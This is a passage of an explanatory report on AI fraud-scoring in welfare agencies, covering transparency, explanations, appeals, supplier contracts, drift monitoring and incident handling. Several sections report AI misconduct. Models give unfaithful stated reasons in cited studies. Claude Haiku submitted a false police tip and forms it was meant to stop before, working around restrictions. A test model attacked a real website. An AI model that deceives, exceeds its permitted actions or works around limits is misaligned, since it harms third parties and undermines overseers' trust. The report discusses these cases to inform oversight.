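But the facts the public most needs are rarely ones a fraudster could use. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* describes one of the department's fraud models, which had been in use for nearly five years before it came out that the model had brought only a minimal financial return, needed retraining and flagged a disproportionate number of overseas claimants. None of this would help anyone cheat, and publishing it earlier could have led to earlier correction. The department has also refused to release details of AI tools on the weaker ground that it intended to publish them later, an excuse the Information Commissioner's Office rejected in September 2025 (ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025)).

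The agency can withhold from the public any item that a dishonest claimant could use to lower a score without telling the truth, such as exact thresholds and the weight of each input, and show it to auditors under a duty of confidentiality. It can publish the system's purpose and the types of data the system uses. Telling claimants that the agency compares their earnings with tax records may deter fraud, because they cannot edit those records.

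False positive rates and precision also pass, but the detection rate is harder to judge. Suppose a false claim brings in €6,000 a year, and anyone the agency catches must repay it plus a €6,000 fine. If the agency catches 90 per cent of frauds, the average fraudster loses €4,800. If it catches 40 per cent, as the model would at its highest threshold, the average fraudster gains €1,200. Publishing a low rate could therefore attract fraud. The agency could withhold the rate for a few months while it improves its checks, but a longer delay would mainly protect a poor system from criticism.

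There is little direct evidence of how much publishing information about a model leads people to game it. Amsterdam described Smart Check in its register before the live pilot, and the city stopped the pilot because of bias and weak results, not because applicants had learned to beat the model. One short pilot cannot settle the question, but an agency that claims the risk is greater should be able to identify which published fact would create it.

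### The benefits agency's entry

The agency publishes its register entry while it is testing the system on old claims, when tenants' groups can still influence whether the system goes live. The file summary gets a separate entry.

| Field | Entry for the fraud score |
|---|---|
| Status | In testing on old claims. No effect on current payments |
| Purpose | To help officers choose which rent-support claims to check. An officer must find evidence before suspending a payment |
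| Legal basis | The rules on requesting documents and suspending payments, with links |
| Data | Claim forms, tax records and claim histories. The model learned from past investigations, which may reflect whom officers chose to investigate |
| Test results | Wrongly flags 5 in 100 honest claims, but 12 in 100 from tenants with irregular earnings. The agency is looking for the cause. Finds 9 in 10 known frauds |
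| Meaning of a flag | 11 of 13 flagged claims are honest |
| Responsibility | Names of the supplier and of the senior official who can stop the system |
| Questions and challenges | A telephone number, a postal address and a link to the appeal rules |
| Withheld | The threshold and the weight of each input, because claimants could use them to avoid checks. Auditors can see both. The official reviews this every six months |

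The line about 11 of 13 flags may produce an unpleasant headline. The agency should explain next to it that random checks would find fraud in only one claim in 100, and let readers decide whether the improvement is worth the intrusion. It should also keep every earlier version of the entry online with its date, so a claimant who disputes a decision from March can see what the agency knew about the model then.

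## Explaining decisions and correcting wrong ones

The benefits agency's register entry describes the fraud model in general terms, but a tenant whose rent support is about to stop needs to know what happened to their own claim and how to correct any mistake.

### From notice to repair

The steps below are in the order in which a tenant needs them.

| Step | What the tenant should get | How it often fails |
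|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement on the claim form, and in any letter about a check, that AI helped to select or summarise the claim | The agency mentions AI only in its privacy policy |
| Reasons | The facts and the rule behind the decision | The letter contains only a score, or the word "irregularities" |
| Data | Copies of the records the officer relied on | They arrive after the deadline for a reply |
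| Response | 28 days to answer before any payment stops | The agency decides first and listens later |
| Internal review | A different officer, who can accept new evidence and reverse the decision | The reviewer only checks that colleagues followed the procedure |
| Outside appeal | An independent tribunal that can restore the payment | The hearing comes after the eviction |
| Repair | Arrears, corrected records and compensation for losses | The agency pays the arrears and nothing else |

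A tenant with 28 days to reply could run out of time while waiting for their file, because the GDPR gives an organisation a month to answer a request for personal data, and up to three months in complicated cases. The agency should therefore enclose the evidence with its first letter. It should include the content of any tip-offs, with the informant's identity removed if necessary, because a tenant cannot rebut a landlord's false report without reading it.

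Internal reviewers cannot correct a fault in decision-making software if all they can do is rerun it, as in Australia's aged-care program. Kenya's data regulator now requires that people who contest an automated decision reach a human with the authority to reverse it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

A correction has to reach everyone who received the wrong information. If the agency told the tax office or a landlord that it suspected fraud, it should tell them it was mistaken. It should also remove the case from the model's training data, or the next version may learn from the error.

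### What the law requires an explanation to contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

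A company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. EFF, an American digital-rights group, similarly concludes from Inter-American human-rights standards that commercial interests may not stop people from understanding a decision that affects their rights. It cites a UN committee's view that the human right to benefit from one's work belongs to human authors, not companies.

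Three laws provide different rights to information about a decision:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15, as in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Solely automated ones with significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic and the consequences |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if they significantly affect a person in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights | A clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
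| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated ones with significant effects | Information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the result |

Article 86 has the widest reach because it also covers decisions that a person signs. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and claimants probably cannot use it before December 2027. Article 22C does not specify how detailed the information must be. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

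A tenant might not be covered by any of the three laws. If the officer uses the score only to select the claim for review and then refuses it because of a payslip, the decision is not solely automated, and the agency could argue that it did not decide "on the basis of" the score. The tenant would then depend on the ordinary duty of public bodies to give reasons, which varies between countries. The agency should explain the AI's role in every case, since working out which law applies would take longer than writing two extra sentences.

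The Dutch data-protection authority is preparing more detailed guidance for solely automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes an April draft that covers the content, timing and presentation of explanations. The draft applies to public and private bodies and would require two forms of explanation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026). EFF makes a comparable distinction between process-based explanations, which show that an agency designed and ran the system properly, and outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind one decision in language the person understands. A tenant needs the outcome-based explanation first, but a lawyer who suspects a wider fault will ask for both.

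### Whether technical explanations are true and useful

Developers have several ways to explain a model's output, and a plausible explanation may be false.

The safest choice is a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or points. Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that any explanation simpler than the model it describes must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. Using a simpler model may sacrifice little accuracy. Elaine Angelino and colleagues (2017) found that three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, an American risk tool. But readable models do not automatically help people find errors. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people predicted the output of a simple, visible model more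 accurately but were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that produced it. Suppose every claim starts with a score of 20. A mismatch between two income figures raises it to 50, a late payslip alone raises it to 30, and both together raise it to 80. SHAP, a common attribution method, averages what each fact adds over every possible order of the facts. The mismatch adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 40. The late payslip adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, which averages 20.

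These shares add up to the 60 points above the starting score, but they are easy to misread. A tenant might conclude that sending the payslip on time would have cut the score from 80 to 60, when the score would have fallen to 50. If the threshold were 55, the tenant would wrongly believe the model would have flagged the claim anyway. Attributions can also hide discrimination. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) built a model that classified defendants by race alone, and the two most popular attribution methods often attributed its decisions to a harmless feature instead.

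A counterfactual statement describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "If the payslip had been on time, the model would not have flagged this claim". Testers can verify it by changing that fact and running the model again. But many such statements may be true of one claim, and the agency chooses which to send. It could pick one that the tenant cannot act on, or one that draws attention away from a questionable input. A counterfactual about the score could also teach a fraudster how to avoid a check.

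A language model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of how it reached an answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then often chose "A" for new questions even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested whether models acknowledged using hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are old, but an agency would need to run similar tests on a newer one before treating its stated reasons as a record of how it reached an answer. A language model should not supply the reasons for a decision, but it may translate or simplify an officer's reasons if someone checks the result.

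Researchers have mostly tested whether explanations help people understand or accept a decision, so there is little direct evidence on whether explanations help anyone overturn a wrong decision. Acceptance can even be a warning sign, because in a small experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019), explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. The most useful explanation for someone who wants to contest a refusal is probably a fact they can check against a document, together with the legal rule that makes the fact relevant.

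### Two refusal letters

A bad letter from the benefits agency could look like this:

> Dear Sir or Madam,
>
> Our advanced verification system has found irregularities in your claim and given it a risk score of 74 out of 100. We have therefore refused it under the Rent Support Regulations. For security reasons, we cannot provide further details.
>
> You may appeal on our website within 14 days. We do not accept new documents on appeal.

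The tenant has nothing to answer. "Irregularities" could mean a typing error or a crime, and a score of 74 is neither. A better letter would come after the tenant has seen the evidence and replied:

> 3 October
>
> Dear Ms Duarte,
>
> We have refused your claim for rent support. To qualify, you can earn up to €3,900 in the three months before you claim. We found that you earned €4,350 between April and June, which is €450 too much.
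>
> You declared €3,300. The tax record that we sent you on 2 September includes another €1,050 from Harbour Foods. You told us that a colleague worked those shifts. We did not accept this because the payslips have your name and bank account on them.
>
> If at least €450 of this money was not yours, or you earned it in other months, you would qualify. A letter from Harbour Foods could prove this.
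>
> Software selected your claim for a check because the two income figures differ. It cannot refuse a claim. I read your documents and made this decision, and a second officer checked it. We are not accusing you of fraud.
>
> You can ask for a review until 31 October by post, by telephone, online or at any of our offices, and you can send new evidence. An officer who has not worked on your claim will decide within 21 days and can reverse my decision. We will pay your rent support until then. If you lose, we may ask you to repay that money in instalments.
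>
> If you still disagree, you can appeal free of charge to the Social Security Tribunal, which is independent of us. The Tenants' Advice Centre can help you. Its number is below.
>
> P. Lindqvist, claims officer

The counterfactual in this letter concerns the income limit, which is public, so it reveals nothing about the model. The sentence about Ms Duarte's colleague is just as important, because it explains why her answer failed and what would make it succeed. Before using the letter, the agency should ask a few tenants to read it and explain what they would do next.

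### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In May 2020 South Africa introduced a grant of R350 a month for working-age adults without an income. It is now R370, or about US$23. The grant reached more than 16 million people in its early stages, according to the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

From April 2022, people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compared each application with government databases on identity, tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also had banks check how much money applicants had received. *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system* (May, 2026) describes this as a service that commercial banks provide under contract. If the database and bank checks disagreed, the bank's result prevailed.

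Both checks made predictable mistakes. People stayed in the databases long after they had stopped studying or receiving unemployment insurance. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the bank check treated every deposit as income, including loans and money that applicants had received for someone else. Someone whose relatives sent R700 towards a funeral would exceed the monthly limit, which was R624 from August 2022.

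Applicants had 90 days to appeal to an independent tribunal, and again could do so only online. The regulations barred them from submitting any evidence that SASSA had not received with the application, and the application form had no place for extra documents. So someone SASSA refused because of an outdated record could not send the tribunal a letter proving the record was outdated. In court, the government defended the checks partly by arguing that appeals would correct wrongful exclusions, but it also conceded that the appeal process was too narrow to do so.

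When the 2022 rules took effect, monthly applications fell from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate stayed at about 69 per cent, so approvals fell in proportion to applications. The government had also tightened the income limit, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the online form. But people who never applied had no refusal to appeal against, so a tribunal could not have helped them.

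The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, which brought the case, cited a 2021 research estimate that the system wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The court did not rule on this figure. Appeal results could not show whether the estimate was right either, because the tribunal could not consider new evidence.

Twala accepted in January 2025 that such a large programme needs protection against fraud, and upheld the form's questions about applicants' money. But the court declared the online-only rule and both automated checks unconstitutional, and found that the government had used them to keep eligible people out and save money. Twala held that income means regular money from work, business or investments. The court deleted the word "not" from the appeal rule so that appellants may submit new evidence. It also struck down the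 income limit and the amount of the grant, which had lost value to inflation.

The court declared it unlawful that between 10 and 15 per cent of approved applicants were not receiving their money each month. The government asked for about two years to fix the problems, but Twala gave it four months to produce plans to pay people on time and raise the grant. The order did not require SASSA to reopen old refusals. Twala varied the order in April 2025.

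By then the government had obtained permission to appeal, which normally suspends an order in South Africa. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government warned that complying could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges questioned whether online applications unfairly exclude people without phones, internet access or digital skills. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November. About eight million people receive the grant, which now runs until March 2028.

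The appeal court may take a different view of the cost or the government's motives, but the fault in the appeal rule does not depend on either, because the government conceded it.

### The fine against Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about those decisions (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low.

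In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint, attributes the first breach to a "complete absence of human intervention". No one therefore had to decide whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful, which would be the hard question at the benefits agency. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Euronext's *Exclusive Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

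The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, nearly half the legal maximum, so it may well deter other companies. It does less for the drivers, who receive none of the money. The French human-rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 of them in 2020, and the decision came six years later. A digital-rights group is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for the drivers.

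### Why few people appeal

Many people do not know they can challenge an automated decision. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. Others lack the time or documents to appeal, or fear that an appeal will draw attention to them. When the sum is small, giving up can be sensible for each person, even if the agency wrongly keeps a large amount in total.

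KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that patients and doctors in the United States appealed 9.9 per cent of the treatment denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2022, and that 83.2 per cent of these appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore overturned 8.2 per cent of all denials, at least in part. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 98 per cent, if every one was wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeals data alone cannot narrow the range.

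The benefits agency could mislead itself in the same way. After two officers have reviewed the year's flags, 792 honest claimants are still under suspicion. If the second officer, like the first, wrongly clears 10 per cent of the frauds, 729 fraudulent claims remain, so 52 per cent of the 1,521 suspensions are wrong. The agency sees only the successful appeals:

| Honest claimants who appeal and win | Suspensions overturned | Apparent error rate |
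|---|---|---|
| 30% | 238 | 16% |
| 10% | 79 | 5% |
| 5% | 40 | 3% |

A more difficult appeal form would therefore make the agency's statistics look better without preventing any errors. To measure the true error rate, experienced officers should re-examine a random sample of suspensions that nobody appealed. If 100 of 200 were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 43 and 57 per cent.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale (2017) argue that a right to an explanation may be a poor remedy for algorithmic harm, partly because it relies on individuals who lack the time and expertise to use it. Each individual also sees only one case. Ms Duarte can show that her income figure is wrong, but she cannot learn from her letter that the model wrongly flags seasonal workers nearly four times as often as other tenants. An agency can even use individual remedies to protect a faulty system, by conceding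 every strong case before a court can review the underlying rule. During Robodebt, officials lost about 29 tribunal cases on averaging and kept using it.

This objection is right about what individual rights can achieve alone, but systemic cases often begin with individuals. The Uber investigation started with drivers' complaints, and statements from refused applicants gave the South African court uncontradicted evidence about the databases. Individual appeals are a good way to discover a fault, and the agency should then be required to check everyone else's case for the same fault.

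### Correcting everyone's case

Suppose a tenant's appeal reveals that the system attached a stranger's earnings to the claim because the two people have similar names. The agency could pay this tenant and close the file. Instead, it should treat the successful appeal as a report of a possible group error:

1. Staff describe the fault as a condition they can search for, such as earnings from a record with a different date of birth.
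2. They search every claim since the fault began, including those of tenants who withdrew, repaid money or moved away without objecting.
3. The agency suspends the recovery of money from everyone the search finds, before it knows who was right.
4. Officers reopen the cases without waiting for applications. They correct a case immediately if the records are sufficient, and contact the tenant only if something is missing.
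5. The agency repairs each person's losses, including late-payment charges on rent, and publishes the number of cases it found and corrected.

If the search finds 400 tenants who are each repaying €100 a month, suspending repayments for three months delays €120,000. The agency can still collect that money from anyone who owes it, but a tenant who loses a home over a false debt may never get it back. Reopening the cases at an hour each would take 400 hours. If the agency waited for appeals and only 5 per cent of the tenants appealed, it would correct at most 20 cases and keep collecting from the other 380.

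The search depends on old records. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but a fault may go unnoticed for years. The agency should keep the inputs and the model version behind each decision for as long as it can demand money based on that decision. It should also let a tenants' group check the search condition for gaps. For example, a search for different dates of birth would miss a father and son with the same name if a clerk had entered the son's birthday on both records.

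## Supplier contracts, monitoring and incidents

The benefits agency can search old claims for a fault only if its supplier's software has kept the right records. The agency has the most power to insist on this record-keeping before it signs the contract for live use.

### Terms to settle before signing

Little research examines the requirements in public tenders for AI. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that buyers rarely turn principles such as transparency and human oversight into requirements that a supplier must meet. The supplier then decides how officials will work with the system. Nari Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees of seven American cities and found that cities could also acquire AI without a tender, through a free trial or a small purchase. The agency should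 therefore apply its terms to every tool used in handling claims, including free ones.

Abbasi and colleagues suggest turning each principle into a requirement and then into a clause. The clause can be mandatory, earn a bidder extra points, or set a test that the product must pass before use. For human oversight, the agency could require that officers can close any flagged file, give points for a clear screen, and have ten officers try the product on 20 files each before launch. The trial would show whether the controls are too awkward to use under time pressure. Abbasi and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal in real tenders.

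The agency's contract needs at least these terms:

| Term | What the agency should obtain |
|---|---|
| Test access | A separate copy of every version to test, and the right to publish the results |
| Audit | Access for auditors whom the supplier does not choose, including to subcontractors' work |
| Logs | Complete records in a readable format, which the agency holds itself |
| Model changes | 60 days' notice, no change without the agency's approval, and the right to keep using the old version meanwhile |
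| Data use | No training on claimants' data for other customers, and proof of deletion at the end |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected fault, including one found at another customer, and a duty to look for faults |
| Limits on use | A complete list of banned uses, which the supplier cannot extend during the contract |
| Off switch | The power to turn off each AI feature separately, without a penalty |
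| Exit | Six months of continued service, all records, and a way to reconstruct old decisions |

The software company may buy its language model from another developer whose terms it cannot change. It should disclose those terms and remain responsible to the agency for the whole product. If the company refuses to give the agency test access, logs, control over changes or the off switch, the agency should buy elsewhere, because it could not carry out its duties without them. The length of the notice periods is negotiable.

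### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can limit what its customer does with a model, and it can influence how the model behaves. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic have fought over both in court.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was written without AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then formally designated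 the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, although Anthropic's chief executive later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation, arguing that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Any buyer could share this concern. A benefits agency, for example, could not plan its work if a supplier might object to a lawful check halfway through the year.

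Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or read what users type. A new version replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. Anthropic could not technically enforce the two bans. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misapplied a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

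On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that motive did not matter. On the point about fixed copies, the majority said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape through training. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not open enforcement of a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused the government's demands. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision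 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, likewise sees a new risk for contractors that set terms of use.

The second designation remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would rehear the case. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling.

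The two courts disagreed about the law and the government's reasons, but their statements about the technology are compatible. A customer with its own copy of a model is protected from sudden changes but depends on the supplier for the next version. If the benefits agency used the supplier's online service, it would be more exposed than the Pentagon, because the supplier may be able to change or withdraw the model at any time. The contract's terms on model changes would therefore matter more.

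The agency should not automatically insist on a contract term allowing "any lawful use", because some supplier limits protect tenants, such as a ban on suspending benefits on the basis of a score alone. Other limits can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the CDC's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. Before signing, the benefits agency should check that the language model will summarise files describing domestic violence or drug use.

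### Monitoring for drift

A model can become less accurate when the claims change, even if the model itself does not. Suppose fraud halves, from 1 per cent of claims to 0.5 per cent, while the model still catches 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claims. The last two rows assume that the two reviewing officers make mistakes at the same rates as before.

| | At launch | After fraud halves |
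|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 900 | 450 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,950 | 4,975 |
| All flags | 5,850 | 5,425 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Flags upheld by both officers | 26% | 21% |
| Honest tenants among those suspended | 52% | 69% |

The number of flags falls by only 7 per cent, so managers who watch that number may notice nothing. The first clear sign is a drop in the share of flags that officers uphold. That share would nearly halve if officers made no mistakes. With realistic error rates, it falls only from 26 to 21 per cent, because officers also uphold flags against honest tenants, and these mistakes hide much of the change. Weak review therefore harms people directly and makes drift harder to detect.

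An alarm has to allow for chance variation in the number of flags upheld each month. At launch, accurate officers would uphold about 75 flags a month. An alarm set to sound at 50 or fewer would give a false alarm in roughly one month in a thousand. After fraud halved, it would have about a 99 per cent chance of sounding in the first full month. With the less accurate officers, an alarm with the same false-alarm rate would have only slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of sounding in that month.

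The same alarm can have a different cause. Suppose fraud stays at 1 per cent, but fraudsters learn to avoid the model and it catches only 450 of 1,000. Precision again falls to 8.3 per cent. The agency should flag fewer people if fraud has fallen, but repair the model if fraudsters are evading it. It can tell which has happened only by checking a random sample of all claims. Its yearly sample of 1,000 would contain about five frauds if fraud has fallen and about ten if it has not, a difference that chance could easily produce. A sample of 4,000 would contain about 20 or 40, but checking it at half an hour per claim would take 2,000 hours. The agency could reserve this larger check for when the alarm goes off.

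If fraud really has halved, the old threshold may no longer be justified. Moving to the "high" setting from the original test would miss 100 more frauds and spare 3,980 honest households an investigation. That is about 40 households for each extra fraud missed, twice as many as at launch.

The agency also needs to watch each group in its impact assessment. If the false positive rate for tenants with irregular earnings rose from 12 to 18 per cent, their flags would increase by 46 per cent, while the agency's total would rise by 20 per cent. Reasonable starting alarms would be:

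| Measure | Alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in each group | Up by half in a week | Stop scoring the group and check the input data |
| Flags upheld, overall and by group | Well below the usual monthly range | Test officers with planted files, then enlarge the random sample |
| Time spent on reviews | Half take under ten minutes | Raise the threshold or add officers |
| Successful appeals | One error that could affect other claims | Search for everyone it affected |
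| File summaries | Any omission on a fixed monthly set of test files | Withdraw the summaries |
| New claims from each group | Down by a tenth without a change in rents or rules | Ask tenants' groups whether people are afraid to claim |

When a group has only two or three flags a week, a 50% increase is not meaningful, so the agency should combine several months of data. RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* relays a broader list from an earlier NIST report, which divides monitoring into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The last row of the table falls under large-scale impacts, which an agency can easily overlook because people who never claim do not appear in its error rates.

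To calculate these measures, the agency must record the model version, threshold, inputs and output for each claim, the documents the officer opened, the decision, the reasons and any later correction. Abbasi and colleagues recommend logging both the system's recommendation and the final decision. The agency needs both to count how often officers decided against the system's recommendation.

### Audits by outsiders

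The people who run a system can get used to its alarms or, after too many, raise the thresholds that trigger them. A body outside the project, such as the national audit office or an equality body with technical help, should therefore audit the system every year and after any major change. The auditors should draw their own sample of claims, including suspensions that nobody appealed, and publish their findings without needing the agency's approval. If the agency hires a private auditor, it should agree the fee in advance and have someone other than the project manager choose the auditor.

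Auditors should also test the response to an alarm. They could trigger one without warning and time how long it takes someone to stop the flags from reaching officers. Even an agency with a good written procedure may find that the only person with the password is away.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude indicated on a form that it might have information about a real case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

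Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, and published a report on 9 October that described other unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In one case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The company notified the agencies involved, suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training.

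The delay was mainly a failure of detection. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, so at least three-quarters of the 81 days had passed before it knew. A contract clause requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have helped little. The benefits agency should therefore also require its supplier to search regularly for unintended actions. The agency also needs a public contact address, because an incident may start in the system of a company it has no contract with. For example, somebody else's AI agent could submit a false report through the agency's tip-off form.

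The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes another search for past incidents. Anthropic had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. All four incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built. Telling a model that it has no internet access is no substitute for blocking that access on the network, and safeguards can fail at a supplier's subcontractors.

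### Full logs and privacy

Anthropic could find those incidents because it had kept the transcripts. The benefits agency would have the same reason to keep complete logs, but its records contain payslips, details of illnesses and the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. A thief or a curious employee with access to a complete log could find all of this in one place.

The agency can keep most of the value of full logs without copying the case files into them. Its log would identify each document by a number and a cryptographic hash, while the document stays in the claimant's file. Analysts can do routine monitoring on records with names removed. Opening an identifiable record should require a reason and a second person's approval, and the system should record who opened it.

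The supplier does not need to see these records either. The government version of Claude records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot access the scores. Under a similar arrangement, the benefits agency's own staff could investigate, and the supplier would receive only the examples it needed to repair a fault. The agency should delete log entries once it can no longer demand money or face an appeal over the decision, unless an investigation is still open.

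### An incident procedure

Suppose the software company mistakenly installs an unapproved version over a weekend. It treats a blank employer field as hidden income, and by Monday noon the number of flags has doubled. The agency would take these steps:

1. **Detect.** An officer, an automatic alarm, a tenant or the supplier can report the problem to one duty manager, who must respond within an hour.
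2. **Stop.** The manager blocks new flags and freezes any decision that relies on flags since Friday. Rent payments continue.
3. **Preserve.** Staff copy the faulty version, its settings, inputs, outputs and logs before the supplier repairs anything.
4. **Notify.** The agency tells the supplier, the authorities and the affected tenants, in plain language and without waiting for a complete explanation.
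5. **Repair.** The supplier restores the approved version, while officers search for everyone the fault affected and correct their cases.
6. **Publish.** Within 30 days, the agency adds to its register entry what happened, how many people it affected and what has changed. It may withhold a weakness that an attacker could still use.
7. **Decide whether to restart.** The senior official compares new test results with the original stopping conditions. If nobody can explain the fault, the model stays off.

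The AI Act sets reporting duties for serious incidents. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Flags that discriminate against migrants could qualify as a serious incident even if no one loses a home.

| Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
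|---|---|---|
| The agency, as deployer | The provider first, then the market surveillance authority | Immediately |
| The software company, as provider | The market surveillance authority | At most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure |
| The agency, after a personal-data breach under the GDPR | The data-protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible |

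The provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hinder a later investigation. These AI Act duties concern high-risk systems, so they will probably not apply to benefits systems until December 2027, but the GDPR duty already applies. Most of these deadlines start when an organisation learns of the incident, so an agency that monitors poorly may meet all of them and still leave tenants without money for months.

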